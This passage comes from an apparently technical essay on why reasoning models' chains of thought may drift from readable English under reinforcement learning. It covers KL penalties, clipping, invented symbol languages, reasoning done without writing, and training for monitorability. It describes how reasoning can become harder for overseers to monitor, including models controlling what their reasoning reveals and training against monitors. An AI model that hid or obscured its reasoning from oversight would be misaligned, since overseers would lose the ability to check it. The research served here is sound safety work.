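Rewards may affect the reasoning even when no grader sees it. Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's training largely explains why Claude's reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models, but that the accidents are not the main cause. On this account, Claude does not sharply separate its reasoning from its output and sometimes reasons in the output, where the reward applies. Habits it learns there could then carry over to the hidden reasoning.

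Kim and Lee's design would prevent this spillover, because the solver's weights stay fixed while the translator trains. But the solver still trains only on correct answers, so its reasoning gets no reward for being readable.

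## When the model is its own listener

A chain of thought only has to work for the model that writes it, whereas a drifted message in the communication games still had to work for a second network. This difference changes what each of the older remedies can do. It also means the model can solve a problem without putting the solution into words, which the games ruled out.

### One network in both roles

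Outcome-based reinforcement learning raises the probability of the right answer $y$ to a question $x$, averaged over the chains of thought $z$ that the model might write. The slope of that quantity has two parts:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\pi(y\mid x,z)\big(\underbrace{\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)}_{\text{writing}}+\underbrace{\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x,z)}_{\text{reading}}\big)\Big].$$

In a game, the first part would change the sender and the second would change the receiver. Here both parts change the same weights, so every update trains the writer and the reader together. A developer can't freeze the reader without also freezing the writer, unless a separate copy does the reading.

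Sharing weights also gives some protection. In Jacob and colleagues' two-message game, meanings reversed when an executor that mostly followed English was paired with an instructor that had learned little of it. If a single parameter $\theta$ governs both roles, that mismatch can't occur. The expected reward is $\theta^2+(1-\theta)^2$, with slope $4\theta-2$, so $\theta$ rises toward English from any start above one half. Real networks share less than this, since a model may understand a word that it would hardly ever write, but a pretrained language model starts well above one half for most common words.

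A language model reading its own chain of thought also still has the question $x$ and can answer from it directly, whereas a receiver in the picture games that got an empty message could only guess. If the text makes no difference to the answer, so that $\pi(y\mid x,z)=\pi(y\mid x)$ for every $z$, the writing part averages to zero, because every chain of thought gets the same reward on average and making one more probable than another doesn't increase it. On such a question, reward doesn't push the wording away from English or keep it there.

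### What each remedy turns into

| Remedy in the games | Closest counterpart in reasoning training | Evidence there |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised anchoring | Readable examples before reward training, and a KL penalty during it | Widely used. DeepSeek gave R1 readable examples but changed other things at the same time. Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-trained model became largely unintelligible despite a small KL penalty. |
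| Grounding | Checking steps against pictures, program runs or formal proofs | Tested. Kancheti and colleagues reduced false claims about pictures, and Chen and colleagues got far more valid logic. Wording that the checks don't cover can still drift. |
| Many partners or tasks | Other models that must be able to use the text, or reward training on many kinds of problem | Partly tested. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier, which learned from many provers, kept solutions checkable by people. |
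| Iterated learning | Retraining a base model on filtered reasoning from a reward-trained one | DeepSeek did this twice for R1 but did not isolate the effect on readability. |
| Frozen language model | A frozen solver whose working a second model rewrites | Kim and Lee kept the solver's accuracy. They did not test the rewritten solutions on people. |

Supervised anchoring, grounding and iterated learning carry over most directly to a reasoning model because none of them needs two agents. Extra partners carry over less directly. In the games, a community changed who the sender had to talk to, but a reasoning model doesn't have to talk to anyone, so the developer has to add and pay for readers that the task does not require.

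Extra tasks may protect against drift less than they did in the games. In Jacob and colleagues' two-message game, the executor saw only the message, so it could not read "push red" one way in one task and the opposite way in another. A language model also sees the question, so it could use a word in a private sense in algebra and in its ordinary sense in chess. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA trained a small model on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The paper lists accuracy gains, such as 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles, but these don't show whether the mixture also reduced drift. Some developers train reasoning and agent skills separately, and *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* warns that the chains of thought in the two settings may then differ significantly. A model that explains its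 algebra clearly might be much harder to follow when operating a computer.

### Dropping the KL penalty, or moving its reference

Developers disagree about whether reasoning training needs a KL penalty. ByteDance and Tsinghua University researchers left it out of *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe. They argued that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long reasoning has to move far from where it started. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, follows them in leaving it out. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective does not refer to the base model without the penalty.

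DAPO reached 50% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 30% for plain GRPO on the same base model. The researchers attribute this gain to five changes that don't include removing the penalty, so the gain is not evidence that the penalty was harmful.

One of those five changes is relevant to drift. The researchers noticed that overlong responses often contained gibberish and repeated words. GRPO first averages the loss over the tokens of each response, so a token in a 10,000-token response gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token one, and long stretches of nonsense get little correction. DAPO weights all tokens equally, which discourages gibberish without a reference model, but only when the response also gives a wrong answer.

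NVIDIA kept the penalty, with a coefficient of only 0.0001, and found that it helped keep the model's output varied and its training stable. NVIDIA attributes the disagreement to the choice of starting model. Teams that drop the penalty often start with a base model that has never learned to reason at length, as in DAPO, while NVIDIA started with a small model that already imitated R1. This explanation seems right, because staying close to a reference model is useful only if that model already writes the sort of reasoning the developer wants.

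As training went on, the penalty came to dominate the objective and the model stopped improving. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since publication, describes the same problem and solution in a method called ProRL. ProRL periodically replaces the reference model with a recent snapshot of the model in training, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. It also restarts the optimizer, the part of the program that tracks past updates. A reference reset moves the starting point up to the model, whereas Elastic Reset moves the model back toward its starting point.

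The survey's formula shows how little this can do for wording. Leaving aside clipping and a correction for slightly outdated samples, each token gets the weight

$$A+\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1\right),$$

where $A$ is the GRPO weight, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the token's probabilities under the reference and the current model. If training has made a word more common than it was in the reference, the second term is negative but never below $-\beta$. With NVIDIA's coefficient, a word that has become 100 times as probable gets a pull of about −0.0001. A correct response gets +1.7 when 4 of 16 are right.

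Even a pull that small might matter for useless words. Reward raises and lowers their frequency about equally, while the penalty always pushes it toward its old level, so over thousands of updates the penalty could keep it close to that level. But a reset ends this effect too, because it sets the pull to zero and makes the model's odd habits part of the new standard.

NVIDIA's own run had a failure also seen in the translation game. In the third stage, responses suddenly grew longer, mainly because the model kept repeating its answer and didn't produce the token that ends the text. The existing penalty had not prevented this, so NVIDIA added another for responses that didn't end properly, and responses became modestly shorter.

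Resets do have advantages when the reward comes from a model of human preferences. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that they worked better than using a weaker penalty from the start or weakening the penalty in stages. Its proposed explanation is that a recent reference keeps the model in a region where the reward model is still reliable. This gives a reason to expect better behaviour under the reward, but has little to do with whether people can follow the text.

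Developers' use of the penalty remains mixed in 2026. Zhang and Ba use a running-average reference, while DeepSeek found that a weak or absent penalty could help in mathematics. More developers seem to agree on fine-tuning on long examples of reasoning before reward training, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) calls common practice. The arguments for and against the penalty are almost all about accuracy and stability, and there are few direct measurements of its effect on readability.

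### What keeps the language in place

Strong pretraining protects English partly by limiting what the model samples, since reward can reinforce only what is sampled. DAPO samples 8,192 responses per round, 16 for each of 512 problems. A phrase found in one response in a thousand appears about eight times a round, while one found in a million appears about once in 120 rounds. The model therefore has almost no chance of sampling a complete private code all at once. Drift has to start from things the model already does occasionally, such as switching to Chinese or leaving out articles.

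Clipping also limits how fast a rare word can spread. Under the usual setting, an update has no incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 20% in one round. The DAPO researchers thought this held back useful exploration and raised the limit to 28%, and NVIDIA used 40%. With limits of 20%, 28% and 40%, a word would take about 47, 35 and 26 rounds, respectively, to go from a probability of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so clipping slows drift but sets no real limit on how far the language can move over a long run.

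Small changes can build up over long training, but long training does not always make a model harder to oversee. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make misbehaviour harder to spot in the reasoning. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor, which suggests that pressure for brevity makes monitoring harder even when the language stays ordinary.

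The strength of that pressure depends on the length at which the penalty starts. DAPO's length penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and then grows steadily to −1 at 20,480, so it doesn't reward abbreviation until a response is already very long. A penalty on every token would reward dropping words at any length.

### Reasoning in invented symbols

Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, applied pressure for brevity on purpose. They had language models invent compact symbol systems and kept the ones that led to right answers in few tokens. The method resembles iterated learning, with selection added:

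1. Show a model worked examples and ask it to design a symbol system that saves tokens. Store each system on a "card" of 500 to 2,000 tokens that lists its symbols, grammar and rules.
2. Have the model solve new problems with each card in its prompt.
3. Pick the correct answers that used the fewest tokens, and give them to the model, along with the cards behind them, to write improved cards. Keep the best old cards as they are.
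4. Repeat for about five generations. For each test question, the model then chooses one or more cards to use.

For example, a model asked for the acceleration of a 2 kg mass pulled with a force of 10 N might use a mechanics card to write just $a=F/m$ and then an algebra card to fill in the numbers. So some of the saving comes from using ordinary mathematical notation and leaving out narration.

Pei and colleagues report that models used a third to a sixth as many tokens with about the same accuracy. The table shows results for two of their four models, a general one and a smaller one trained on R1's reasoning.

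| Model and test | Ordinary reasoning | Invented symbols | Saving in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 54.2%, 983 tokens | 54.0%, 209 tokens | 4.7 times |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH500 | 89.3%, 845 tokens | 89.4%, 206 tokens | 4.1 times |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 46.8%, 4,572 tokens | 45.2%, 2,038 tokens | 2.2 times |
| R1-trained 8B, GPQA | 73.2%, 5,380 tokens | 73.1%, 1,326 tokens | 4.1 times |
| R1-trained 8B, MATH500 | 91.2%, 3,544 tokens | 88.1%, 1,753 tokens | 2.0 times |
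| R1-trained 8B, AIME | 86.2%, 8,190 tokens | 82.5%, 2,979 tokens | 2.7 times |

The headline saving does not hold on the hardest mathematics. On AIME, the saving was a factor of 1.6 to 2.7 across all four models. The R1-trained model also lost three to four points on both mathematics tests. These counts leave out the cards, which the model has to read.

The weights never changed in this experiment, so it counts against the idea that a frozen language model keeps its English. Lazaridou and colleagues' frozen captioner kept its English because the sender could only choose among 20 of its samples. A card doesn't impose that limit, because it changes the model's input and therefore the probability of every word that follows.

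Each model also did better with cards in the language it had invented itself. Qwen3-8B scored 47.7% on GPQA with its own cards and 42.1% with cards from the smaller Qwen3-4B. The smaller model scored 45.1% with its own cards and 43.5% with the larger one's. Pei and colleagues call this a "dialect mismatch". In another test, two much larger models did about as well with Qwen3-8B's cards as with ordinary reasoning, so the mismatch isn't always serious, but that test didn't include cards written by the larger models themselves. Pei and colleagues warn that such symbols may be harder for people to audit, and suggest having a smaller model write a readable explanation afterwards. Like Kim and Lee's translations, that explanation might not match the reasoning that produced the answer.

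Their theory gives a lower limit on the length of reasoning, equal to the information needed to settle the answer divided by the most that one token can carry. For a question with 1,000 equally likely answers and a target accuracy of 90%, the formula requires about 8.5 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry up to about 17 bits, so the limit allows a model to write only the answer. Written reasoning is long because it includes the working, and a model that can do the working internally doesn't need to write it.

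### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Until recently, models had to write out their reasoning to solve difficult problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) attributes this to the transformer's architecture, which limits how much a model can work out before it produces the next token, so longer calculations have to pass through the text.

That limit is moving quickly. The UK AI Security Institute tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any steps, and rated each problem by how long it would take a strong competition student. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say in the technical report on these tests, *Evidence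 & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

OpenAI traces the ability partly to pretraining. Base models with lower perplexity reason better without writing, and some changes in architecture also help. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. The post also notes reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its internal layers repeatedly. According to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI denies that this design, or any direct pressure on the reasoning text, explains Astra's gain.

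Strong pretraining therefore gives a model a firm hold on English but also lets it do more without using English. Retraining on a model's own output has a similar drawback, since OpenAI found that model-generated data, like reinforcement learning, can make models better at controlling what their reasoning shows. The remedies in the table don't address this because they act only on text the model writes.

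To address this gap, Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, follow the usual training with a reward for chains of thought that are informative about the model's output. They measure this with mutual information, which is high when knowing the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict. The reward doesn't use a monitor, so the model has none to learn to fool. Monitoring improved in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor through compression in one, training against a monitor in another and fine-tuning on synthetic documents in the third.

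However, mutual information, like the task reward in the games, stays the same if a one-to-one rule turns English into scrambled text. The reward encourages a model to put its reasoning into the text, but something else has to keep that text readable.
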